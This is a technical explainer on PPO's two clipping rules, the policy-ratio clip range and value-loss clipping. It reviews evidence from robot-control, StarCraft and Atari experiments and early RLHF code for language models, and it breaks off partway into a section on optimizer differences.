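# PPO clipping from control benchmarks to language models: the policy-ratio clip range and value-loss clipping

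## The two clipping rules in PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which trains a neural network by letting it act and rewarding the results. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO reuses each batch of experience for several small updates, and a clipping rule limits how much the network can gain by changing its behaviour on any one batch. OpenAI's code has a second clipping rule for a companion network that predicts future reward.

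Researchers later applied PPO to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a score fitted to human preferences. In experiments on simulated robots, clipping the value loss did not help and may have hurt. A moderate clip range for the policy ratio worked reasonably well on every task tested, though some tasks did better with a narrower or wider one. Some language-model recipes kept value-loss clipping anyway. Whether the robot findings hold for a model that picks each word from tens of thousands of candidates depends largely on how the two rules affect each sample.

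### Policy, return, advantage and critic

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives a state, takes an action and collects a reward. The policy, π, is the network that turns a state into a probability for every possible action, and the agent draws its action at random from those probabilities. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, usually with later rewards discounted (by a factor of 0.99 per step in Schulman and colleagues' robot and Atari experiments). Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

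The basic recipe is to raise the probability of actions that turned out well and lower the probability of those that turned out badly. "Well" needs a yardstick, since a return of 50 is good in a state where the agent usually gets 20 and poor where it usually gets 80. The critic, or value function, supplies the yardstick: it is a network V that predicts the expected return from a state. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, write the advantage of an action as

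A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. A positive advantage means that the action was better than the policy's average action there. Nobody knows Q exactly, so PPO estimates the advantage from the rewards that followed and from the critic's own predictions. A poor critic therefore produces poor advantages, and a rule that touches only the critic can still change what the policy learns.

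The usual formula for the policy gradient assumes that the current policy generated the data. Each update changes the policy slightly, so a batch of samples strictly supports only one. Discarding the batch after one step would be wasteful, but Schulman and colleagues warn that repeated steps on the plain objective often lead to destructively large changes in the policy. They designed PPO to make repeated steps safe. In their robot experiments, the agent acts for 2,048 steps, and the optimizer then passes over those samples ten times in groups of 64, taking 320 gradient steps on one batch. In their Atari experiments, eight copies of the game supply 128 steps each, and three passes in groups of 256 give 12 gradient steps. Andrychowicz and colleagues call PPO "on-policy" only in a loose sense, because most of its updates use data from a slightly older version of the policy.

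To correct for this, PPO weights each sample by the policy ratio:

r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Here π_old is the policy that collected the data and π_new is the policy after some updates. If an action had probability 0.10 when the agent took it and has probability 0.12 now, its ratio is 1.2. The average of r·A over the batch estimates how much better the new policy would do than the old one. This estimate is reliable only while the two policies are similar, and the trust region is the set of policies close enough to the old one for the estimate to hold. PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), explicitly limits the distance between the two policies and enforces that limit with computationally intensive second-order methods. PPO is designed to achieve a similar effect with ordinary gradient steps.

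### Ratio clipping

For each sample, PPO maximizes

L = min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

The clip function leaves r unchanged if it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer bound. Schulman and colleagues suggest setting the clip range ε to 0.2, which clips r to between 0.8 and 1.2. For Atari, they started ε at 0.1 and reduced it steadily to zero during training.

The formula is easier to follow with numbers. The table takes ε = 0.2 and an action whose advantage is either +2 or −2.

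| Advantage | Ratio | r·A | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.1 (inside the range) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | yes |
| +2 | 1.3 (above it) | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| +2 | 0.7 (below it) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | yes |
| −2 | 0.9 (inside the range) | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | yes |
| −2 | 0.7 (below it) | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| −2 | 1.3 (above it) | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | yes |

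When the advantage is positive and the ratio is inside the range, the two terms are equal, and the gradient raises the action's probability as usual. When the ratio rises past 1.2, the clipped term is smaller. It stays at 2.4 however much further the ratio rises, so its gradient is zero and the sample stops contributing to the update.

A negative advantage reverses this. Inside the range, the gradient lowers the action's probability. Once the ratio drops below 0.8, the smaller term stays at −1.6 and the sample again contributes nothing to the gradient. OpenAI's tutorial page *Proximal Policy Optimization* simplifies the formula on this basis, because only the upper limit matters when the advantage is positive and only the lower limit when it is negative.

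People tend to forget the remaining two rows, in which the ratio is outside the range on the wrong side, so that a good action has become less likely or a bad one more likely. This can happen because one network sets all the probabilities, so an update driven by other samples can change this one too. The minimum in the formula keeps the gradient nonzero here, and the update pushes the action's probability back toward the range. The formula sets no upper limit on this push. The gradient of an unclipped sample is r·A times the gradient of the action's log-probability, so a bad action whose ratio had reached 10 would have ten times the gradient weight it had at the start, when its ratio was 1.

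At the start of a batch, π_new and π_old are the same network, so every ratio equals 1 and the first update is never clipped. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) observe in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that this update is identical to a step on the unclipped objective. This assumes that the same software computes both probabilities, which is normal for robots but less so for language models. Clipping can take effect only from the second update on, so it does nothing in a recipe that makes one update per batch. With more updates, how often it takes effect depends on their number and size.

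Clipping the ratio removes the incentive to move the policy further outside the range, but it doesn't keep the policy inside. A single large step can carry a ratio from 1.1 to 1.5, and once a sample's gradient has vanished, nothing in that sample's own term brings the ratio back. OpenAI acknowledges on the tutorial page that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one. As a separate safeguard, its teaching code stops updating on a batch once the average distance between the two policies passes a threshold.

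PPO software usually logs a clip fraction, which is meant to be the share of samples whose gradient the rule has removed. The logged number can be too high because some code, such as labml's annotated implementation, *Proximal Policy Optimization*, counts every ratio outside the range, whatever the sign of the advantage. For the six rows above, it would report four clipped samples, though only two have lost their gradient. Implementations also differ on the lower limit. Andrychowicz and colleagues use 1/(1 + ε) instead of 1 − ε because it is more symmetric, treating halving and doubling a probability as changes of the same size. With ε at 0.2, the difference is small (0.83 against 0.80).

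The policy ratio concerns one action, the one that the agent happened to take. A trust region concerns the whole distribution over actions, and there are two common ways to measure how far a distribution has moved. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which TRPO uses, is the average of log(π_old / π_new) over actions drawn from the old policy. The total variation distance is half the sum, over all actions, of the absolute change in probability:

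D_TV = ½ · Σ | π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s) |

The total variation distance equals the amount of probability that has moved from some actions to others. If the probabilities of three actions change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a tenth of the probability has moved, so the total variation distance is 0.1. The KL divergence is about 0.047. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.5, and whether clipping applies depends on which action the agent drew and on the sign of that action's advantage.

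Half the average of |r − 1| over actions drawn from the old policy is exactly the total variation distance between the old and new policies. Ratio clipping tests each sample separately, although the test makes more sense for the average. A single ratio can be a noisy estimate of that average, especially when many actions are rare.

### Value-loss clipping

The critic learns by regression. For each state in the batch it has a target, V_targ, which is the estimate of the return that PPO formed after seeing what happened, and training reduces the gap between prediction and target. In the paper by Schulman and colleagues the critic's loss is the plain squared error, (V − V_targ)². OpenAI's released code has something else:

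L_V = max( (V − V_targ)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − V_targ)² )

V_old is the critic's prediction for the same state from before the current round of updates. The code computes two squared errors, one from the new prediction and one from the new prediction clipped to within ε of V_old, and takes the larger. This is the pessimistic choice, like taking the smaller term in ratio clipping, because training minimizes the value loss but maximizes the policy objective.

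Suppose the old prediction was 1.0, the target is 2.0 and the clip range is 0.2. After some updates the critic predicts 1.3, so the unclipped error is (1.3 − 2.0)² = 0.49. Clipping reduces the prediction to 1.2, which gives an error of (1.2 − 2.0)² = 0.64. The loss uses the larger error, 0.64, which does not change if the prediction moves a little. The gradient is therefore zero, and the loss does not push the prediction any closer to the target, because it has already moved by more than the permitted 0.2.

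If the prediction had instead fallen to 0.7, the unclipped error would be 1.69 and the clipped one, measured from 0.8, would be 1.44. The unclipped error is now larger, so the critic still receives a gradient that pushes the prediction back up. Policy clipping likewise allows a move in the wrong direction to be corrected.

With these numbers, the gradient is zero for every prediction between 1.2 and 2.8. This includes 2.0, which matches the target exactly but still has a loss of 0.64. Above 2.8, the unclipped error is the larger one again and its gradient pulls the prediction down. If the target stayed at 2.0, the critic would need about five batches to get there from 1.0, ignoring overshoot and the influence of other samples.

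Value clipping never removes a gradient when the target lies within ε of the old prediction, because any prediction that leaves the range has then already passed the target or moved away from it. The rule can act only where the old prediction differed from the target by more than ε. In OpenAI's code, the target is the old prediction plus the advantage estimate, so these are the samples whose advantage (before any rescaling) is larger than ε in absolute value. Clipping can keep a single extreme return from moving the critic far in one batch, but it can also slow learning in the states where the critic has most to learn. The formula alone does not determine which effect is stronger.

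The policy ratio has no units, so a clip range of 0.2 means the same thing in any task, but the critic's prediction is in units of reward. Engstrom and colleagues note that the standard code uses the same ε for both rules. If discounted returns in a task reached 200, changing the critic's prediction by more than 0.2 per batch, a thousandth of the return, would not lower the loss any further. OpenAI's robot code divides rewards by a running estimate of the spread of returns, which brings the predictions to a scale where 0.2 is less strict. The strictness of value-loss clipping therefore depends on how rewards are scaled, and a result obtained under one reward scale may not hold under another.

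The rule entered common use without a published argument for it. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe it as part of the original implementation but absent from the PPO paper, and the documentation of Stable Baselines, a library derived from OpenAI's code, lists it among the modifications that OpenAI did not document. A code comment in a copy of the file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, gives its purpose as reducing variability while the critic trains. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports that several widely used libraries later built their PPO to closely match ppo2, the version that contains the rule.

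### A robot, an Atari player and a language model

Both formulas use only states, actions, probabilities and returns, so they apply unchanged to a language model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) describes how these terms apply to dialogue. The state is the dialogue so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the score comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons of responses. The inputs to the formulas differ greatly across the three settings.

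| | Simulated robot | Atari player | Language model in RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Numbers describing the body, such as joint angles and speeds | The last four screen images, shrunk and in grey | All the text of the dialogue so far |
| Action | A list of real numbers, one per motor | One joystick or button move | One token |
| Number of actions | Infinite (a continuous range) | At most 18 | Tens of thousands |
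| When reward arrives | At every step | Whenever the score changes | Once, when the response is complete |
| Starting policy | Random network, actions centred on zero | Random network, all moves about equally likely | A model that already writes competent replies |

The robot's policy outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution for each motor, and the action is sampled from those distributions. The policy ratio is therefore the new policy's probability density at the sampled action divided by the old policy's. PPO treats the motors as independent and multiplies their densities together, as ICLR Blog Track explains. If each of six motors has a ratio of 1.04, the ratio for the whole action is about 1.27, which is above the upper limit of 1.2 set by a clip range of 0.2. For a language model, PPO instead computes a separate ratio for each token, and one token's ratio can't be used to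 infer the ratios of the others in the response.

Shifting the mean of the bell curve also smoothly raises the density of a whole group of similar robot actions and lowers it elsewhere. A language model assigns a separate probability to each token. At any point in a sentence, most tokens in the vocabulary have a probability close to zero, and a robot policy with a broad bell curve has no real equivalent of a token with a one-in-a-million chance.

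The timing of reward matters mostly for the critic. A robot's critic receives a new reward at every step to compare with its predictions, while a language model's critic must predict partway through a response a score that arrives only at the end. RLHF also initializes the critic differently. The robot and Atari code gives it random weights, so its early predictions carry no information. Zheng and colleagues instead copy its initial weights from the reward model, which was trained to score complete responses but not fragments.

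The starting policy may be the deepest difference. A robot that starts with random movements has to change nearly all of its behaviour, so a limit on each change determines how fast it learns. In RLHF, the policy starts as a copy of a language model already trained on written examples, and the aim is to adjust it without losing what it has learned. Zheng and colleagues tried skipping the training on written examples and failed. Large changes are mostly a danger in RLHF, which has another safeguard against them that is easy to confuse with ratio clipping when reading the literature.

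### Other limits on the update

The same training code uses several techniques with similar names. Reward clipping limits the reward before PPO computes any advantage. The Atari code replaces each reward with its sign (+1, 0 or −1). Gradient clipping scales down the whole update, keeping its direction, when its length exceeds a limit (0.5 in OpenAI's code). Ratio clipping removes the contributions of individual samples without shrinking the rest.

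The reference-model KL penalty is a charge on the reward for moving away from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Zheng and colleagues write the total reward for a response y to a prompt x as

R_total = R(x, y) − η · KL( π(y | x), π_ref(y | x) )

where R(x, y) is the reward model's score, π_ref is the frozen starting model and η sets the price. They apply the charge token by token, so that a language model receives some signal before the end of the response even though the score itself comes last. In one of their main experiments η was 0.05. This is also distinct from a variant of PPO in the original paper, which replaces ratio clipping with a KL penalty measured from the policy that collected the batch.

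Ratio clipping compares each policy with the one before it, so its comparison point moves with every batch. Suppose a token's probability rises by 10 per cent on each of twenty batches. No ratio exceeds 1.1, so clipping with the usual range of 0.2 never takes effect, yet the token ends up 6.7 times as likely as it was at the start. The reference-model penalty measures the whole drift because its comparison point stays fixed. By the end, with η at 0.05, the penalty estimated from that token alone is about 0.1 each time the token appears.

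## What the control experiments found

Most of the evidence on PPO's two clipping rules comes from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to move simple bodies. Hopper is a single leg with three motors, HalfCheetah and Walker2d are two-legged runners with six, Ant has eight and Humanoid has seventeen. The networks are small and a run often lasts only a million steps, so researchers can train thousands of agents with different settings.

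The studies seem to disagree about how much clipping matters. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers changed only the clipping, while others also retuned the learning rate and other settings each time.

### Clip ranges in the original paper

Schulman and colleagues compared clip ranges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on seven MuJoCo tasks, including Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. For each clip range, they trained three agents per task for a million steps, a total of 21 runs, and scored each run by its average reward over the last 100 episodes. They rescaled the scores on each task so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

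The comparison also included PPO with no limit on the update and PPO with a KL penalty in place of clipping. The penalty's coefficient, β, was either fixed or adaptive. An adaptive β doubled after a batch if the KL divergence was too far above a target and halved if it was too far below.

| Limit on the update | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Ratio clipping | ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
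| Ratio clipping | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Ratio clipping | ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.003 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 1 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 3 | 0.72 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 10 | 0.69 |

A clip range of 0.2 scored highest. The table has no error bars, and each setting was run only three times per task, so the 0.06 difference in score between the ranges 0.2 and 0.1 may be noise. At 0.3, clipping scored slightly below several of the KL penalties, so its advantage over them depended on the range.

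The average score of −0.39 without any limit is weaker evidence for clipping than it looks, because one task, HalfCheetah, lowered it heavily. On that task, the unlimited version ended up far worse than a random policy. If the scores on the other six tasks were zero or better, the HalfCheetah score must have been about −2.7 or lower to produce that average. The average is therefore a poor guide to how unlimited updates did on the other six.

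Schulman and colleagues also tuned only the clip range and the KL settings. Every version used the same learning rate, 0.0003, and made ten passes over each batch. A learning rate that works with clipping may be too high without it. The experiment shows that PPO with these settings needs some limit on the update, but it doesn't show that an unclipped version would fail if the settings were tuned for it.

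### PPO without ratio clipping

Engstrom and colleagues tuned PPO separately with and without ratio clipping. For the unclipped version, they turned clipping off by setting ε to 10³² and ran a grid search over combinations of learning rates and what they call code-level optimizations. These are features of OpenAI's code that the PPO paper omits or barely mentions, such as reward scaling and a learning rate that falls during training. For standard PPO, they kept OpenAI's choice of these features and searched over the clip range and learning rates. The selected clip range was 0.2 for all three tasks.

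The table gives average rewards with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Each entry comes from at least 80 agents.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3292 (3157–3426) | 2513 (2391–2632) | 806 (785–827) |
| PPO without ratio clipping | 2867 (2701–3024) | 2371 (2316–2424) | 831 (798–869) |
| PPO with ratio clipping but no code-level features | 2735 (2602–2866) | 2142 (2008–2279) | 674 (656–695) |
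| TRPO | 2791 (2709–2873) | 2043 (1948–2136) | 586 (576–596) |
| TRPO with code-level features | 3050 (2976–3126) | 2466 (2381–2549) | 1030 (979–1083) |

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that PPO does about as well without clipping. This is consistent with the results on Hopper and Humanoid, where the intervals overlap. On Walker2d, PPO with clipping scored 425 points more, or about 15 per cent, and the intervals don't overlap. The comparison also favours the unclipped version, because Engstrom and colleagues searched over code-level features only for that version. They acknowledge that a similar search might have improved standard PPO.

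The Humanoid result deserves less weight than the other two because both versions of PPO scored low, and two versions that have barely learned a task tend to get similar scores. For comparison, the best configuration that Andrychowicz and colleagues found on an earlier release of the task averaged 3,987 over the whole of training.

The study's evidence for the code-level features is stronger. PPO with these features and no clipping beat PPO with clipping and none of the features on all three tasks, though only narrowly on Walker2d. The largest gain in reward from adding the features to PPO or TRPO was between 421 and 557 points, depending on the task. The largest change from switching between the PPO and TRPO update rules was between 99 and 242 points.

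After the grid search, PPO without clipping had a policy learning rate five to seven and a half times lower than standard PPO's: 0.0000725 versus 0.0004 on Walker2d, 0.00006 versus 0.0003 on Hopper, and 0.00002 versus 0.00015 on Humanoid. Smaller steps keep the new policy closer to the old one, so the lower rates probably limited the update in place of clipping. The search changed several other settings too, and Engstrom and colleagues did not vary the learning rate alone, so the size of its effect is unknown. They also left out HalfCheetah, where the version with no limit on the update had failed badly in 2017.

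In a separate test on Humanoid, Engstrom and colleagues measured how far the policy moved between updates. The largest ratio in the batch consistently exceeded 1 + ε even with clipping on. This is weak evidence against clipping, since the largest of roughly 2,000 ratios can be extreme when nearly all the others are inside the range. The average KL divergence is more informative. It stayed small in both versions of PPO, but it peaked halfway through training and then fell with the code-level features, and kept rising without them. Both versions clipped the ratio the same way, so the features must have caused the difference.

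### A quarter of a million agents

Andrychowicz and colleagues ran a far larger study, training over 250,000 agents on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid with a single program that had more than 50 adjustable choices. Changing one choice at a time can mislead, because a clip range that works well at one learning rate may work badly at another. Drawing all the choices at random would not work either, since almost any random combination contains at least one setting that prevents learning.

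They therefore sorted the choices into eight groups of related settings. In each experiment they drew the choices in one group at random, along with the learning rate, and kept the rest close to OpenAI's defaults. They trained three agents for each configuration and took the median score. An agent's score was its average reward throughout training, so an agent that learned quickly scored higher than one that reached the same level later.

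Their main statistic is the 95th percentile. For each clip range (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5), they took all the configurations with that range and found the score that only 5 per cent of them beat. This score estimates how well someone could do with that range after trying about 20 random combinations of the other settings in the group, since the best of 20 random draws beats the 95th percentile about 64 per cent of the time. An average would mostly reflect how many of the random combinations performed very badly.

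This method is good for comparing choices after tuning, but it can't show how well a choice prevents failed runs. Suppose a clipping rule kept half of all configurations from collapsing but made no difference to the best tenth. The 95th percentile would be the same with or without the rule, although anyone who could do only one training run would want it. Taking the median of three agents can also hide failures, because one failed run in three barely changes the median.

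The method also lets each clip range benefit from whichever learning rate suits it, so two ranges with similar percentiles may still need different learning rates.

One experiment compared six policy losses, the formulas that turn advantages into updates. PPO did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth, HalfCheetah. Plain policy gradient and V-trace did worst. Plain policy gradient doesn't use the policy ratio or limit the update. V-trace weights each sample by the ratio and caps the weight, at a value between 1 and 2 in this experiment. Unlike PPO's clipping, the cap never removes a sample's gradient, so an action with a positive advantage can keep gaining probability however much it has already gained. Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that keeping the new policy close to the old one is crucial for learning from limited data.

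This is hard to reconcile with the good results that Engstrom and colleagues got without clipping. Too high a learning rate can't fully explain the difference, because the random draws included 0.00003 and 0.0001, which are close to the values that suited unclipped PPO. The scoring may explain some of it. An unclipped method that needs small steps to stay stable would learn slowly and score lower on an average over all of training, even if it reached the same final reward, which was what Engstrom and colleagues focused on. The plain policy gradient and V-trace losses also differ from PPO's in more than the absence of clipping.

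Andrychowicz and colleagues found that clip ranges of 0.2 and 0.3 did reasonably well on every task, while 0.1 or 0.5 did better on some. They recommend starting at 0.25 and trying values on both sides. Their lower limit of 1/(1 + ε) differs more from the original 1 − ε as ε grows. At ε = 0.5, their limit is 0.67 and the original is 0.5, so their results for 0.5 come from a somewhat stricter rule than the original formula with the same ε.

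The experiment on policy losses tested 2,000 configurations per task. Dividing these among six losses and four clip ranges leaves only about 83 for each range, so the 95th percentile depends on about the best four. A second experiment, on normalization, gives a firmer estimate because it tested the same four ranges with about 500 configurations each.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried adding KL penalties and constraints to PPO. These helped only on HalfCheetah, where the benefit hardly depended on how strict the constraint was. The researchers suggest that ratio clipping already keeps the new policy close enough to the old one to make a KL limit redundant.

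### Value-loss clipping

Only one of the two large ablations found that value-loss clipping hurts, though people sometimes cite both as evidence against it. Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to ablate four of their nine code-level features: value-loss clipping, reward scaling, network initialization and learning-rate decay. They trained agents on Walker2d and Humanoid with all 16 on/off combinations of these features. For each combination, they kept the five agents trained at the best learning rate, which gave 80 agents per task. They then compared the rewards of the 40 agents with a given feature to those of the 40 without it.

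"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" reports that reward scaling, initialization and the falling learning rate each had a significant effect, and that the highest rewards required all three. It doesn't include value-loss clipping in that list, which suggests that any effect of the clipping was small by comparison but doesn't show that it hurts.

Andrychowicz and colleagues found that value-loss clipping hurt performance at every threshold they tested (0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0) compared with no clipping, and they recommend leaving it out. They varied the learning rate, the advantage estimator and the number of parallel environments at the same time. They trained about 60,000 agents in total, three for each of 4,000 configurations per task. Each threshold appeared in roughly 800 configurations per task.

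The experiment did not test OpenAI's default threshold of 0.2. That value lies between 0.1 and 1.0, which both did worse than no clipping, so it would probably have done worse too. The default configuration divided the critic's targets by their standard deviation. If the threshold applied to these rescaled values, a threshold of 1.0 allowed the critic's predictions to move by a full standard deviation on each batch, and even this loose limit hurt performance.

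The same experiment included the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. It did worse than squared error on all five tasks, regardless of the threshold between the two regimes. Value-loss clipping and the Huber loss both weaken the critic's response to large errors, so they may hurt performance for the same reason, though this explanation was untested in this experiment.

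These results leave open whether value-loss clipping makes training more stable. According to a comment in OpenAI's code, it is meant to reduce variability, but a 95th percentile combined with a median of three agents is poorly suited to detecting that. If value-loss clipping mainly prevented occasional very bad runs, this design could miss the benefit and still detect the slower learning. The finding holds for people who tune their settings and want the best result on a robot task, but it is weaker evidence about a single expensive run.

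Andrychowicz and colleagues found that value normalization, which rescales the critic's targets, was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Engstrom and colleagues had found a form of it helpful on Walker2d. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because they turned off value-loss clipping for their normalization experiment. If they are right, the effect of value-loss clipping depends partly on how the code scales rewards and values.

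### When the clip range matters

In a more recent MuJoCo study, *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper*, Mustafaoglu, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that PPO's return on Walker2d fell by a factor of three when they moved the clip range ε away from 0.2. They found that their own method, which trains several copies of PPO on the same batch in different orders and combines the results, was less sensitive to the range. An independent replication would be useful, because sensitivity in ordinary PPO makes their method look better. A drop this large is still hard to reconcile with the view that the range hardly matters.

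The results probably differ because the experiments were designed differently. An ablation normally changes one setting and leaves the others at their defaults, which were chosen to work with a clip range of 0.2. Andrychowicz and colleagues instead measured how well each range could perform after a search over other settings. A wide range might need a lower learning rate or fewer passes over the data, and their search would find that combination. PPO can therefore be fairly insensitive to the clip range after retuning, even if it is sensitive to it when the other settings are fixed.

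The number of passes PPO makes over each batch matters. On Hopper, Mustafaoglu and colleagues trained three agents for each number of passes they tested.

| Passes over each batch | Average return | Distance moved in the final update (relative to 2 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 884 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2,222 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3,210 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1,584 | 5.3 |
| 40 | 1,296 | 10.4 |

A KL-based measure of how far the policy moved grew tenfold and the return collapsed after 10 to 15 passes, even though PPO's ratio clipping was meant to discourage large updates. On Ant, quadrupling the number of passes cut PPO's return from 2,142 to 232 in a comparison with eight agents per method. Mustafaoglu and colleagues split each update into a part that follows the most efficient direction of improvement and a remainder that, to a first approximation, moves the policy without improving the objective. On Hopper,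 the useful part grew about sevenfold between 2 and 40 passes, while the remainder grew elevenfold and made up 87 per cent of the total by 40 passes.

Very narrow clip ranges can instead limit learning. In *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to find household objects and found that it learned far less with ε = 0.001 than with ε = 0.2. The narrower range removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than 0.1% per batch, so slow learning is expected. The comparison is too extreme to help anyone choose between 0.1 and 0.3.

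The best clip range could also depend on how many motors the body has. The policy ratio is the product of the motors' individual ratios, so a range of 0.2 is stricter for a body with more motors. If every motor's ratio rose by the same amount, Hopper's three could each rise by about 6 per cent before the product reached 1.2, but Humanoid's seventeen could each rise by only about 1 per cent. None of these studies tested whether this explains why different tasks favour different ranges.

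For MuJoCo, the evidence supports starting with a clip range of 0.2 to 0.3. It also supports the claim that the exact value matters little, but only if the user also retunes the learning rate and the number of passes over each batch.

### StarCraft and Atari

Games with discrete actions are closer to the language-model case than robot control is, though they have far fewer actions than a language model has tokens in its vocabulary.

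Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested clip ranges on StarCraft battles where a team of 2 to 27 units, each controlled by a separate agent, fights computer-controlled opponents. Ranges of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 often led to worse play. A range of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps, including some of the hardest, but its final results were consistently high and varied less between runs. Yu and colleagues advise keeping the range below 0.2 and adjusting it to balance learning speed against stability.

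This contradicts the MuJoCo advice to start at 0.25, even though a wide clip range would normally seem less risky with few gradient steps per batch. Yu and colleagues recommend at most 10 passes over the batch on difficult tasks and usually don't split it, so PPO takes about 10 gradient steps per batch, compared with 320 in the robot experiments by Schulman and colleagues.

The agents' need to cooperate may be the reason. They all learn at once, so each one's teammates behave differently from batch to batch. Yu and colleagues suggest that smaller updates keep those changes manageable. If so, the finding has more to do with teams than with discrete actions, but they did not run a single-agent version to separate the two.

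The StarCraft experiment also used the same ε for the policy ratio and the value loss, so narrowing the range tightened both clips, and either change could have caused the improvement. The results therefore don't show whether value-loss clipping helps in games, and they are only indirect evidence about the policy-ratio range.

Schulman and colleagues tested one set of PPO settings on 49 Atari games, with three runs of 10 million steps on each, and did not compare clip ranges. The clip range and learning rate both fell to zero during training, so the limit tightened as the updates became smaller. They compared PPO with two other policy-based methods: A2C, which has no clipping, and ACER, which also learns from stored past experience. PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training on 30 games, against 18 for ACER and 1 for A2C. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER led on 28 games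 and PPO on 19.

These results show that PPO can learn Atari games quickly with a clip range that starts at 0.1. They don't show that 0.1 is better than the 0.2 used in the robot experiments, because the two sets of experiments also differed in network, learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data. A2C also differs from PPO in more than clipping, so its poor results can't be attributed to the lack of clipping alone.

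Engstrom et al. and Andrychowicz et al. trained their agents only on MuJoCo, so their findings about value-loss clipping and the clip range are direct evidence about continuous control. Applying those findings to Atari assumes that they also hold there, which they did not test.

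## The case for keeping the inherited settings: early RLHF and PPO-max

When OpenAI first applied RLHF to language models in 2019, its researchers reused the PPO code that the company had built for robots and games, including both clipping rules. Several open training libraries still contain the same two rules, often with the same values.

The case for keeping these settings is mostly practical, because they have worked before and testing alternatives takes far more compute on a language model than on a simulated robot. PPO-max, the recipe Zheng and colleagues published in 2023, is based on more experiments than most recipes, but few of those experiments test either type of clipping on its own.

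### OpenAI's 2019 code

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model learned to continue passages from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. A reward model fitted to people's choices among four candidate texts scored each response.

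In "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences", Ziegler et al. (2019) trained the policy with PPO2, the version of PPO in OpenAI's Baselines library that includes value-loss clipping. They list the batch sizes, the learning rates, a discount factor of 1 and four passes over each batch, and say they left the other parameters at their defaults. They give no clip range for the policy ratio or the value loss in their description of the training.

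Each batch held 1,024 responses for the style tasks or 512 for summarization. Each pass used the whole batch at once, so PPO took only four gradient steps per batch, compared with 320 in Schulman and colleagues' robot experiments. The first step on a batch is never clipped, so the two clipping rules could affect at most three of the four.

Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra later reproduced this work and described the code in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). Their version closely matched OpenAI's learning curves on the style tasks, although they had to replace some original data that had been corrupted or lost. They confirm that the 2019 code clips the value loss as Baselines does, and give the policy-ratio clip range as 0.2.

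They don't give the range for the value loss, but it was probably 0.2 as well. An old configuration file for TRL, a library for training language models, sets both clip ranges to 0.2; a copy is still on Hugging Face. The file also sets a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000 for the controller that adjusts the reference-model KL penalty, the same values OpenAI used for its style tasks. Whoever wrote the file seems to have copied OpenAI's settings.

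If the value-clipping range was 0.2, it was stricter than the same range would be with unscaled rewards, because OpenAI's code divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. In a 24-token response, only the last token receives the reward model's score, and the other 23 receive just the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the scores to a variance of 1 on the starting model's responses. If the KL penalties are negligible, the variance over all tokens is then about 1/24, and dividing by the standard deviation multiplies each score by about five.

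The critic would therefore have to predict returns with a standard deviation of about 5, while value-loss clipping removed any benefit from moving a prediction more than 0.2 per batch. Its output layer started at zero, so reaching a return of 5 would take about 25 batches. A style run had about 1,950 batches, so this would be a short delay at the start. The limit could matter more later if the scores changed quickly.

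### The same clip range with a different optimizer

Huang and colleagues also measured how far the policy moved during the first two passes of training. They found that translating the code from TensorFlow to PyTorch changed the updates even though the clip range stayed at 0.2.

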